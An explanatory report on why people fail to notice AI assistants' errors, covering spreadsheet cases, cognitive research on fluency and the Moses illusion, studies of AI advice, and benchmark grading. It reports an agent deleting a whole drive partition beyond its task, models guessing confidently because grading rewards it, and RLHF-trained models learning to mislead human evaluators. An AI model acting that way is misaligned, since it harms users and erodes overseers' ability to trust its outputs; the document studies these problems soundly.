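# Why users fail to notice AI errors

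## What has to happen before a user notices an AI error?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions, write code, summarise documents and build spreadsheets. They run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and generate a likely continuation of whatever a user types. Some of their output is wrong, and people often use it without noticing. Psychologists, computer scientists and human-factors researchers (who study how people work with machines) have investigated why. Much of what they know comes from older technology: aircraft automation, medical imaging and office spreadsheets.

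After an AI assistant makes an error, several things must happen before the user corrects it. An *error signal* must appear, which is any sign that an output may be wrong, such as the user's own doubt, an error message, a contradiction, a bad outcome or another person's objection. The user must then become suspicious, review the output, find the mistake and repair it. *Review* means deliberately checking the output against other evidence, so rereading an answer and deciding that it still sounds right doesn't count. If any step fails, the error stays in the work. An error that remains after whatever review took place is an *escaped error*.

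### A budget with one bad cell

Suppose a user keeps four quarterly costs in a spreadsheet column: 1,500; 1,100; "1200 est."; and 1,300. Excel treats the third entry as text because of the "est." The user asks an assistant for a formula for the year's total, which should be 5,100.

The assistant might write =B2+B3+B4+B5. Excel can't add text to a number, so the cell shows the error code #VALUE!. Or the assistant might write =SUM(B2:B5). SUM ignores text and adds the rest, according to Microsoft's *SUM function* help page, so the cell shows 3,900, which looks like an ordinary total but is 1,200 too low.

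(The "est." matters. As ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' institute, points out, the plus sign converts text into a number if the text contains only digits. With a plain "1200" in a text cell, the plus formula would return the right total and SUM would still skip the cell.)

The error code is a *visible failure*, a mistake the user can see without checking. The short total is a *silent error*, a mistake that produces no error signal when the user relies on it. Microsoft reasonably recommends SUM over plus signs, because plus formulas break when text turns up or when someone deletes a column. Plus formulas can also produce silent errors. If someone inserts a row, the formula leaves it out, and Microsoft warns of "incomplete results that you might not catch".

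Excel can put a small triangle in the corner of a suspect cell, and Microsoft's *Detect formula errors in Excel* lists the rules that trigger it. One rule flags numbers stored as text, and another flags formulas that leave out neighbouring cells. Neither rule applies to this budget, because "1200 est." isn't a number and the formula's range covers every cell. Microsoft adds that a sheet with no triangles may still contain errors.

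### Where the steps fail

When a spreadsheet shows #VALUE!, the user has no total to use and has to look for the problem. But a user who sees the wrong total, 3,900, won't get past the second step without already having a rough total in mind.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar conditions for people whose job is to oversee AI systems. The relevant information has to be available, and the overseer has to detect it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and a workable way to intervene. The same conditions apply, on a smaller scale, to the user with the budget.

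Users often don't review the AI's output. In the *TableTalk* (2025) user study, participants built spreadsheets with two AI tools and did very little testing or debugging with either. Evaluators then found formula errors in spreadsheets made with both tools.

Users can also review an answer and still miss the error. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people who inspected spreadsheets without software found 54 of 97 errors, or 56%. Two checking programs found almost none. People, not AI, made those errors, but the 56% rate is typical of inspection work in general. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that lone software inspectors find 40% to 60% of all errors and groups find 70% to 80%. It also reports that proofreaders catch about 85% to 95% of typos that produce a non-word ("ther" for "there") but only about 70% of those that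 produce another real word ("love" for "live"). A wrong but plausible number, such as 3,900, is like a real-word typo.

A reviewer who stops after finding 54 errors has no way of knowing that there are 43 more. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) makes this point about spreadsheet developers, who take pride in the errors they fix but don't know how many remain.

Finally, some errors come to light too late to repair. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies 695 publicly reported incidents with AI agents, a term it uses broadly enough to include chatbots. In 152 of them, nobody noticed the error before it affected later actions or other people. In 60 the problem was visible but left no useful time to act, in 42 an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a human failed, and in 42 nobody could properly undo the damage (an incident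 can fall into more than one group). One agent, while clearing a single project's cache, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Wang and colleagues note that the counts don't show how common each failure is. The counts also leave out any error that nobody discovered.

Losses along the way multiply. For errors that a signal brings to light:

P(corrected) = P(signal) × P(suspicion | signal) × P(review | suspicion) × P(found | review) × P(repaired | found)

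If a user has a 56% chance of finding the error and a 90% chance of completing each of the other four steps (an invented and rather generous figure), all five steps succeed about 37% of the time, so nearly two errors in three would get through. A user who routinely checks everything skips the first two steps, which is a large part of the appeal of routine checking.

### Five sources of error signals

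*Using Social Cues to Recognize Task Failures for HRI* (2023), a survey of human-robot interaction, reproduces Sellen's classification of how people discover their own errors, based on a diary study of 600 everyday errors. People perceived themselves doing the wrong thing, saw the consequences, ran into an external limit, or remembered later; other errors came to light only because someone else noticed. A person who pastes in an assistant's formula didn't write it, so they have no slip of their own to perceive and need some other signal that the formula is wrong.

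**The user's own doubt** comes soonest, within seconds of reading. It can concern one particular claim, but it is vague and usually requires some knowledge of the subject. Users can also easily doubt themselves instead of the answer ("perhaps the third quarter was cheaper than I remember"). Often they feel no doubt at all, because a wrong answer can feel just as right as a correct one.

The output may contain a contradiction or an admission of uncertainty. If the assistant supplies the SUM formula and also writes that the year's costs come to 5,100, the mismatch between that figure and the total in the cell is there from the start. This is the most direct signal that the assistant made a mistake, but the user still has to read closely enough to see it.

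**The task** produces crashes, failed tests and error codes, usually moments after the user tries the output. These make it clear that something is wrong, but much less clear whose fault it is. #VALUE! could mean a bad formula or bad data, and in the budget a person typed the "est.". A user who fixes the cell and moves on may learn nothing about the assistant. Some errors also break nothing. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from Lovable, an AI app builder, that wrote a login check with its logic reversed, so it blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. Nothing in the build or publishing process caught the flaw, and more than 170 applications went out with it.

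**Later outcomes** can take months or years to reveal an error. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) analyses 121 publicly reported spreadsheet incidents. An error in the ventilation specification for an Edinburgh children's hospital remained in a design spreadsheet for eight years, and the completed building then needed £16 million of remedial work. The cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com paid out A$10.5 million by mistake and took seven months to notice because it had no check comparing the payment with the intended refund. These are severe, public cases. Thorne and Collins note that the archive misses quiet errors, although field audits and experiments have found errors in roughly 1% to 5% of cells. Even when an outcome appears, it is only weak evidence of its cause. A budget that runs 1,200 over at the end of the year could reflect a faulty formula or higher prices.

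**Other people** may object at any time, from a colleague the same afternoon to a stranger after publication, and their objections can be very specific. The consultancy Deloitte gave an Australian government department an A$440,000 report that contained fabricated references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm identified them once the report was public. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published an influential finding on public debt and growth. When Herndon and colleagues obtained the spreadsheet, they found that its averaging formula left out five countries. Such an objection is directed at whoever signed the work. It can also reflect on an AI assistant, but only if someone knows that one was involved.

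Outcomes and other people can also supply *ground-truth feedback*, which is information, independent of the assistant, about whether its answer was correct. A feeling of doubt can lead a user to review the answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer is correct.

### Misses, false alarms and reliance

An output is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts it or questions it, in the sense of flagging it as wrong.

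| | User accepts | User questions |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| **Output is wrong** | Miss | Caught error |

*Overreliance* occurs in the miss cell, where the user accepts an AI output that is wrong. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also include handing over tasks that the user shouldn't delegate. They stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not an attitude like trust. A user can distrust an assistant and still paste in its formula because the budget is due at five. The opposite failure, underreliance, includes rejecting correct answers.

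*Automation complacency* is reduced monitoring of an automated system that has seemed reliable. The term describes how closely a user checks the system, so a user can be complacent without harm if the assistant happens to be right. Wang and colleagues describe a Tesla owner who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his fatal trip, Autopilot was active for 37 minutes, and he had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings.

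Overall accuracy can hide which kind of mistake a person makes. Say Ana and Ben each judge 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. Ana accepts everything. Ben flags 7 of the wrong outputs and also 7 of the 90 right ones. Both make 90 correct judgments, yet Ana has let through every error and Ben has stopped most of them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate two things that accuracy mixes together: sensitivity (d′), the ability to tell signal from noise, and the criterion (c), the amount of evidence a person wants before reacting. If H is the share of wrong outputs that a person flags, F is the share of right outputs that the person flags, and z converts a proportion into a score on the standard normal curve, then

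d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

For Ben, H is 0.70 and F is about 0.08, which gives a d′ of about 1.9 and a c of about 0.45. The positive c means he leans towards accepting.

*Discrimination* is how well a person or a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches the actual frequency of being right. It is easy to have one without the other. An assistant that claims 90% confidence in every answer, and is right 90% of the time, has perfect calibration but no discrimination, because the user can't tell from the scores which tenth of the answers to check.

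### Experiments with many wrong answers

Waiting for natural errors is a slow way to study how people respond to wrong answers, so many experiments make the assistant wrong far more often than it is in ordinary use, sometimes half the time or every time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the suggestion was wrong. The review cautions against applying those figures directly to clinical practice.

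The drop is a measure of what people do *given* an error. How often errors get through in use depends on another number as well:

share of all answers that are wrong and accepted = P(wrong) × P(accepted | wrong)

If people accept 70% of wrong answers, an assistant that is wrong half the time leaves 35 accepted errors per 100 answers, while one that is wrong 5% of the time leaves 3.5. The experiment measures the 70% acceptance rate but not the assistant's error rate. If every answer in an experiment is wrong, it also can't measure false alarms, where people reject correct answers, so a participant who rejects all the answers without evaluating them gets a perfect score.

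The 70% figure also may not hold when errors become rare. The clearest evidence comes from research on visual search, which shows that people miss targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that most search experiments put a target in 50% or 100% of trials. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the real rate in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) also found that when people labelled images, misses fell and false alarms rose as targets became more common. Pooling several people's judgments mostly helped,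 but it didn't reduce misses when only 10% of the images held a target.

The size of the effect may well differ between looking for a weapon in a suitcase and reading a paragraph from a chatbot. But if the direction is the same, an experiment that shows people far more wrong answers than they would normally see makes them look more vigilant than they would be with an assistant that seldom fails.

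## Why does a wrong answer feel the same as a right one?

The user's own doubt is the earliest sign of an error, but many wrong answers never prompt it. People start to doubt an answer when it conflicts with something they know, expect or have worked out for themselves. If they have nothing to compare it with, they have no reason to look again.

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Asked how much the ball costs, most people first think of 10 cents. The correct answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20, but people have to do that addition to see the mistake.

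Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, review research on how people monitor their own thinking. They compare this monitoring to a thermostat because it runs in the background and a drop in certainty can make a person think harder. People can sometimes sense their own mistakes. In experiments with puzzles like the bat and ball, and with a task of judging whether one number lies exactly halfway between two others, participants reported a stronger "feeling of error" after wrong answers than after right ones. The experimenters gave them no chance to reconsider, so it is unclear whether the feeling would have led them to correct their mistakes.

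Those participants had worked on the problem. Someone who types the puzzle into an assistant and reads "10 cents" hasn't. That reader is in the same position as the budget user with no rough total in mind. (This goes a step beyond the research, which mostly measured how people feel about answers they produced themselves.)

### The feeling of rightness

Often an answer comes to mind at once, together with a *feeling of rightness*, the sense that it is correct. Valerie Thompson and colleagues measured this feeling in 2011. Participants judged as fast as they could whether a conclusion followed logically from its premises, rated how likely it was that their answer was right, and then judged again with unlimited time.

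Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, repeated the procedure with 40 students and 48 arguments. The students rated how right their first answers felt on a seven-point scale, with an average of 5.35 for answers they later kept and 3.86 for answers they later changed. They spent 11.4 seconds rethinking when they kept an answer and 20.1 seconds when they changed it. Students spent less time rethinking when they felt surer (an average correlation of −0.44).

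The usual interpretation, that a strong feeling of rightness makes people stop thinking, is reasonable. But these findings are correlations, and a problem's difficulty might itself make an answer feel less right and make people take longer.

According to Ackerman and Thompson, people judge their answers by indirect cues, and one of the most common is how quickly the answer came to mind. A quick answer feels right even when it is wrong. In the bat-and-ball problem, the wrong answer, "10 cents," comes quickly because $1.10 splits neatly into $1.00 and 10 cents.

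Stewart and colleagues slowed the computer mouse on half of the trials, which added about three seconds to the first response, but the ratings barely changed (5.12 at normal speed, 5.10 when slowed). They conclude that the feeling depends on how fast an answer comes to mind rather than how long it takes to enter. But the students' ratings were only weakly related to how soon they began to respond (an average correlation of −0.17), so speed can't be the only cue.

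Their accuracy figures are harder to use. The paper's table of examples lists this argument as valid: no butterflies are insects; some rabbits are insects; therefore some butterflies are not rabbits. It isn't valid, because the premises allow every butterfly to be a rabbit. The error is easy to miss because the conclusion is true. The table also lists a valid argument as invalid. If the scoring followed the table, many answers were marked incorrectly, although the ratings and times would be unaffected.

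It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI answers, because the reader didn't generate them. The closest evidence in Ackerman and Thompson's review comes from anagram experiments in which people saw a proposed solution after varying delays. The review cites this work as a demonstration that speed itself affects certainty. An AI assistant's answer is also a proposed solution, and it usually appears within seconds.

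### Easy reading as a sign of truth

Readers also use *fluency*, the ease with which they read and understand a text, as a cue. *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008) summarises several experiments in which people were more likely to judge a statement such as "Orsono is a city in Chile" true when the print colour made it easy to read. People were also more likely to accept a saying that rhymed ("woes unite foes") than one with the same meaning that didn't ("woes unite enemies").

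Song and Schwarz explain this through familiarity. Familiar material is easy to read, so people take ease as a sign that they have seen a claim before. They then infer that other people probably believe it, and that it may be true if many people do.

Treating ease of reading as a sign of truth is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it fails when a text is easy to read for some other reason, such as a clear font or competent prose. Assistants write competent prose whether or not their claims are true, so fluency does little to help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

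### Missing an error in something you know

Research on the *Moses illusion* shows that readers often fail to notice a wrong statement even when they know the correct fact.

Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, people usually answer "two", although they know that Noah had the ark. Erickson and Mattson first reported this effect in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) gives the original figures. On four such questions, participants who knew the facts, and knew that some questions might be faulty, still answered as if the question were correct 52.3% of the time. The rate fell to 26.5% when Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements, with the wrong name at the front, and asked people to mark them true or false. An AI assistant's answer is also a statement, so the lower figure may be the fairer comparison, although few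 users are asked to mark an answer true or false.

The wrong name has to be close to the right one. The illusion disappeared when "Nixon" was used in place of "Moses". Similarity in sound can help, as well as similarity in meaning. *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions* describes people accepting a question about the famous line Louis Armstrong spoke when he first set foot on the moon, even though they knew he was a jazz musician.

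People seem to miss the slip, rather than notice it and politely answer the question the experimenter must have meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this, as Speckmann and Unkelbach recount, by telling some participants to answer literally and others to overlook small inconsistencies. If people noticed the error and then ignored it, answering literally should have been easier, because they could skip the step of ignoring it. But participants were slower and made more errors when they had to answer literally.

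According to Song and Schwarz, the best-supported explanation is that people check text in two passes. They first match it roughly against what they know, and they inspect the wording closely only if something doesn't match. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water, so "Moses" passes the rough match and the reader never starts the second check. The reader knows the fact that would expose the error but doesn't compare it with the text.

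Speckmann and Unkelbach tried to eliminate the illusion. In one experiment they gave 200 people 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them faulty, each with the option "This question can't be answered in this form". Participants still gave the illusory answer to 52.6% of the faulty questions. Afterwards the experimenters asked for each fact directly ("Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?"). When they counted only the faulty questions for which a participant could supply the fact, the rate was 52%.

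Paying for accuracy helped a little. In a later experiment with 315 students, some gained 30 cents for each correct answer and lost 30 cents for each wrong one, so they could earn up to €12. They fell for 40% of the faulty questions, compared with 48% for students with no money at stake, but they weren't reliably better at identifying the faulty questions as unanswerable.

Specialists can miss such errors too. Speckmann and Unkelbach reversed two names in the published discussion of their results, writing that participants might recognise that it wasn't Noah who took the animals, yet be unable to produce the correct name, "Moses".

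Song and Schwarz's experiments connect the illusion with fluency. They gave 32 students the Moses question in either a clear black font or a grey script that was harder to read. 15 of the 17 students who saw the clear font (88%) answered "two", compared with 8 of the 15 who saw the script (53%). A second experiment asked 60 students what swallowed Joshua in the Bible (it was Jonah who was swallowed), and the illusion fell from 47% with the easier font to 23% with the harder one.

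But in the first experiment, students who read the harder font also did worse on a sound question, which asked which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The share who correctly said Switzerland fell from 88% to 53%. The second experiment showed a smaller drop, which could have been chance. The harder font seems to have made students warier of whatever answer came to mind first, right or wrong. In signal detection terms, that is more like a change of criterion than a gain in sensitivity. Both experiments were also small and used only one faulty question each, so they are a poor basis for making AI answers harder to read.

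### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

A person with no answer and no way of judging one can still decline to answer, but people do this less readily than they might. Ackerman and Thompson report that as time passes, people settle for answers they are less sure of, sometimes with confidence as low as 20%, even when they can answer "I don't know."

Shaw and Nave (2026) found that people who consulted an AI that made errors became less accurate but more confident. Their experiments didn't measure how often people declined to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured this in five experiments with 3,132 participants, to test whether AI advice makes people even less willing to decline.

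All participants answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as what pet Asenath has in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The team chose details that online text rarely mentions, so that the language model in the study, Step 3.5 Flash, would get them wrong. Asenath has a cat, but the model's answers included a capuchin monkey, a falcon and a dove.

In Study 1a, participants in the AI group could put each question to the live model. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so from Study 1b onwards the researchers showed one of three answers saved from the model for each question. In Studies 1a to 3, participants saw an answer only if they asked for it. In Study 4, it appeared automatically. From Study 2 onwards, half the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

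| Study | Participants | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (advice unasked) | 853 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
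| | | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice available, people almost stopped declining, and it made little difference whether they had asked for the advice. Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without money at stake it averaged 29.6 in the group without AI and 75.9 in the group with it. With money at stake the figures were 37.7 and 73.5. (Study 2 also has the lowest rate of declining without AI, perhaps because asking people how confident they are encourages them to guess.)

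Study 4 shows most clearly where the extra errors came from. Out of every 100 questions with no money at stake, people without AI declined to answer 35, got 27 right and got 38 wrong. People who saw AI advice declined 1, got 7 right and got 92 wrong. The 54 extra wrong answers replaced 34 refusals and 20 correct answers, so the advice misled people even on some questions they could have answered correctly.

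Participants with AI advice copied nearly all of it. By the paper's answer key, one of the 18 saved answers was acceptable (a green turtle) and another was partly right (a white football kit, but with the wrong trim). Someone who copied everything would score about 6%, or 11% if the kit counted. In Study 4, these participants scored 7%.

Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. In Study 3, participants with money at stake asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for those without. In Studies 3 and 4, money raised the share of correct answers among people with AI advice but not among those without it. One sentence in the paper's results states the reverse, but the figures are clear. Money also made people with AI decline about 6 percentage points more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken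 this effect. None of the three experiments that tested the prediction supported it.

Most of the gap remained, even though declining to answer was often the better bet. Under the payment rule, answering pays on average only if you have a better than even chance of being right. Going by the averages in Study 4, people lost about 39 cents over the six questions with AI advice and about 4 cents without it. But given how sure people in Study 2 said they were, answering must have looked like a good bet.

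We can learn little from these experiments about how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the advice was almost always wrong by design. When the team put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026, the models were often right, although all three failed the hardest question, about the car a character drives in an Italian comedy. Nobody yet knows whether the rate at which people decline to answer falls as much when the advice is usually right. Answering more often would also be sensible in that case.

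### Trust, cost or fluency?

Marcoccia and colleagues leave three explanations open. People may trust the AI. When an answer is available, people may see less downside in committing to one. Or fluent text may remove the feeling of uncertainty that would otherwise make people pause.

Low stakes probably don't fully explain why people copied the suggestion. If they had copied it merely because it was there and answering seemed to risk little, they should have reported low confidence, but they reported about 75 out of 100. Stakes do seem to matter somewhat, since people declined to answer a little more often when errors cost them money. Trust and fluency could each explain the high confidence, and the five experiments don't distinguish between them.

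An experiment could test whether trust is the cause by keeping the suggested answers the same and changing what participants are told about their source. Some could be told that the suggestions came from a program that usually gets such questions wrong, or that a computer picked them at random from a list of guesses. If trust is the cause, these participants should decline to answer about as often as people with no AI. If they still hardly ever decline, merely seeing an answer is enough to keep people from declining.

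An experiment could test this by varying the penalty for a wrong answer from nothing to something painful, and offering "I don't know" and "use this suggestion" as buttons that take equal effort to press. If this explanation is right, people would choose "I don't know" much more often as the penalty rose, but their confidence in the suggestion would not fall.

Fluency is difficult to test on its own. The researchers could put the same claims into halting, badly punctuated sentences, but clumsy writing might also make people trust the AI less. They would need to attribute the style to something else, such as a faulty transcription program, and ask about trust separately. They would also need to include some correct suggestions, because Song and Schwarz's students became warier of right answers as well as wrong ones.

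In any such experiment, half of the participants should also write down their own answer before they see the suggestion. Marcoccia and colleagues write that people abandoned answers they knew "or could have reached". Someone who abandons a known answer has felt a conflict and sided with the AI, but someone who could have reached an answer and read the suggestion first may never have felt one. Participants in the five experiments were never asked for their own answers beforehand, so the results can't show which happened.

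### Would any confident source do the same?

The five experiments compare AI advice with no advice. None of them includes a human adviser, a printed source or a web search, so they can't rule out that a friend who sounded sure, or a film encyclopedia, would have misled people just as badly.

The older research suggests the objection is at least partly right. In Erickson and Mattson's 1981 study, participants missed errors when they had only printed questions to read. Speed and ease of reading could make an answer from any source feel right.

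Marcoccia and colleagues reply that people usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view. But people in those studies start with a view of their own, and they would have had none on many of the film questions. The team also suggests that AI is riskier than a web search, because a search can turn up sources that disagree while an assistant gives a single answer. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

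Researchers could easily test this directly by showing people the same 18 saved answers, word for word, and attributing them to an AI, another participant or a film encyclopedia, while a fourth group got no advice. If people declined equally rarely with all three sources, the AI label would not explain why they rarely decline.

Even then, AI would offer an answer more often than a friend or a film encyclopedia. When asked what pet Asenath has, Step 3.5 Flash offered a monkey, a falcon and a dove. Most friends have no idea, and most film encyclopedias don't mention it, so a person who consulted them would have good reason to say "I don't know".

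## Why do models present wrong answers as confidently as right ones?

Step 3.5 Flash could also have answered "I don't know" to the question about Asenath's pet, which would have given the user a reason to look elsewhere. Models are able to say this but rarely do, partly because of how developers train and grade them.

Developers build a language model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In *post-training*, developers adjust it to make its answers more useful, which is also their chance to remove errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain why errors arise in the first stage and survive the second. (A *hallucination* is a plausible but false output.)

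### Facts with no pattern

A model trained on enough text rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow patterns it could learn. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts: 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

The paper shows that pretraining leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. The proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Suppose we use the model as a classifier, counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. We test it on a mixture of half true statements and half random false ones. Then, roughly,

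share of false statements the model writes ≥ 2 × share of statements it misclassifies

(The full version subtracts two terms. One is small when false statements far outnumber true ones, and the other is small when the model's probabilities fit the training text well.)

If a fact follows no pattern and never appeared in the training text, a model can only guess whether a statement about it is true. It misclassifies close to half of such statements, so nearly everything it writes about these facts is false. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has just finished pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

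None of this makes wrong answers inevitable, because a finished assistant can decline to answer.

### How grading rewards a guess

Developers compare models on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore never lowers a model's score, and raises it on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

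A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On a benchmark of 3,650 such questions that gives points only for correct answers, a model that always guessed would score about 10 points and a model that always declined would score none. The benchmark would rank the guessing model higher, even though that model would give about 3,640 wrong dates.

Vague answers also score no points. A model may only have grounds to say "sometime in autumn", but only an exact date gets the point. This probably helps explain why wrong answers are so specific. A reader who sees "30 September" can't tell whether it is a guess.

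Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10 and may rate "I don't know" below a "fair" answer that contains a falsehood. Letting the model search the web reduces errors, but the same scoring still rewards a guess when the search doesn't find a certain answer.

### A penalty that makes declining worthwhile

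The obvious remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)k

This is more than zero, the score for declining, only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence level t, set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for the penalty:

k = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5, 3 points for t = 0.75, and 9 points for t = 0.9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, answering would be worthwhile above a confidence of two-thirds.) Marcoccia and colleagues' payment rule was the t = 0.5 case.

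OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a companion article, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions with a single right answer. The last three rows of this table apply different penalties to the published percentages.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 1% | 52% |
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Score per 100 questions, no penalty | 24 | 22 |
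| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) | −201 | −56 |

With no penalty, the older o4-mini scores slightly higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With any of the penalties, it falls far behind, and both models score below zero, so a program that declined every question would beat them. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right only 46% of the time, so a user would be mistaken to assume that it is probably right when it answers a question on this test.

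Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold in the instructions for each question. If the penalty for wrong answers is secret, developers have to guess how cautious their model should be, and no single model is best for every penalty. If the model is given the threshold, the best policy is always to answer when its confidence exceeds that threshold and otherwise decline. They also want to change the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a few extra hallucination tests would have little influence alongside hundreds that reward guessing.

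The arithmetic is sound, but it is less certain how much of the problem comes from benchmarks. OpenAI accepts that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Evaluations influence which models developers build and release, and this part of the case is an argument about incentives rather than an experiment. The table also contains some evidence against a strong version of that argument, because OpenAI released a model that declined half the questions and was slightly less accurate than its predecessor. Researchers could test the argument directly by training two copies of one model, one with the penalty and one without, and comparing their errors in ordinary use.

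### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

A penalty helps only if the model's confidence has some discrimination. Without it, the model would have to answer everything or nothing.

The evidence is mixed on whether models can judge their own confidence well. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which a model's internal activity helped predict whether its statements were accurate. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a literature survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes studies with conflicting results. One found errors made with high certainty across many models and tasks. Another found that models trained to reason at length sometimes reinforced their own errors when they reviewed their work.

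OpenAI points out that recognising a limit can be easier than answering correctly. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in the language, but a model with some knowledge has to judge which ones it can answer. If that is right, confident errors should be most common where a model has partial knowledge, and more training won't necessarily remove them.

Newer models don't always decline to answer more often than older ones. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (a system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks), Anthropic reported that the model declined factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, when neither had web access. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score is right answers minus wrong ones, the additional answers were wrong slightly more often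 than right. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert something false when the harm seemed low. In an earlier 2026 card, the company described hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6.

### Training on human approval

Benchmarks can explain why a model answers when it should decline, but they don't fully explain why its wrong answers are so persuasive. A likely reason is that developers also train models to give answers people approve of.

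In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the raters miss an error, the reward model learns to score that kind of error well, and training makes it more common even if nobody intends it.

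*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training methods. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five hired evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it and write their own tests. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

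The team trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and once with a general one based on users' preferences between chatbots.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF | All judgments mistaken, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
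| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The first pair of columns covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in accuracy can't explain the rise. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models' accuracy barely improved.

The evaluators didn't put in less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after, and with the programs they spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the team trained models on correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and their errors misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the faulty reward caused the problem, not RLHF itself.

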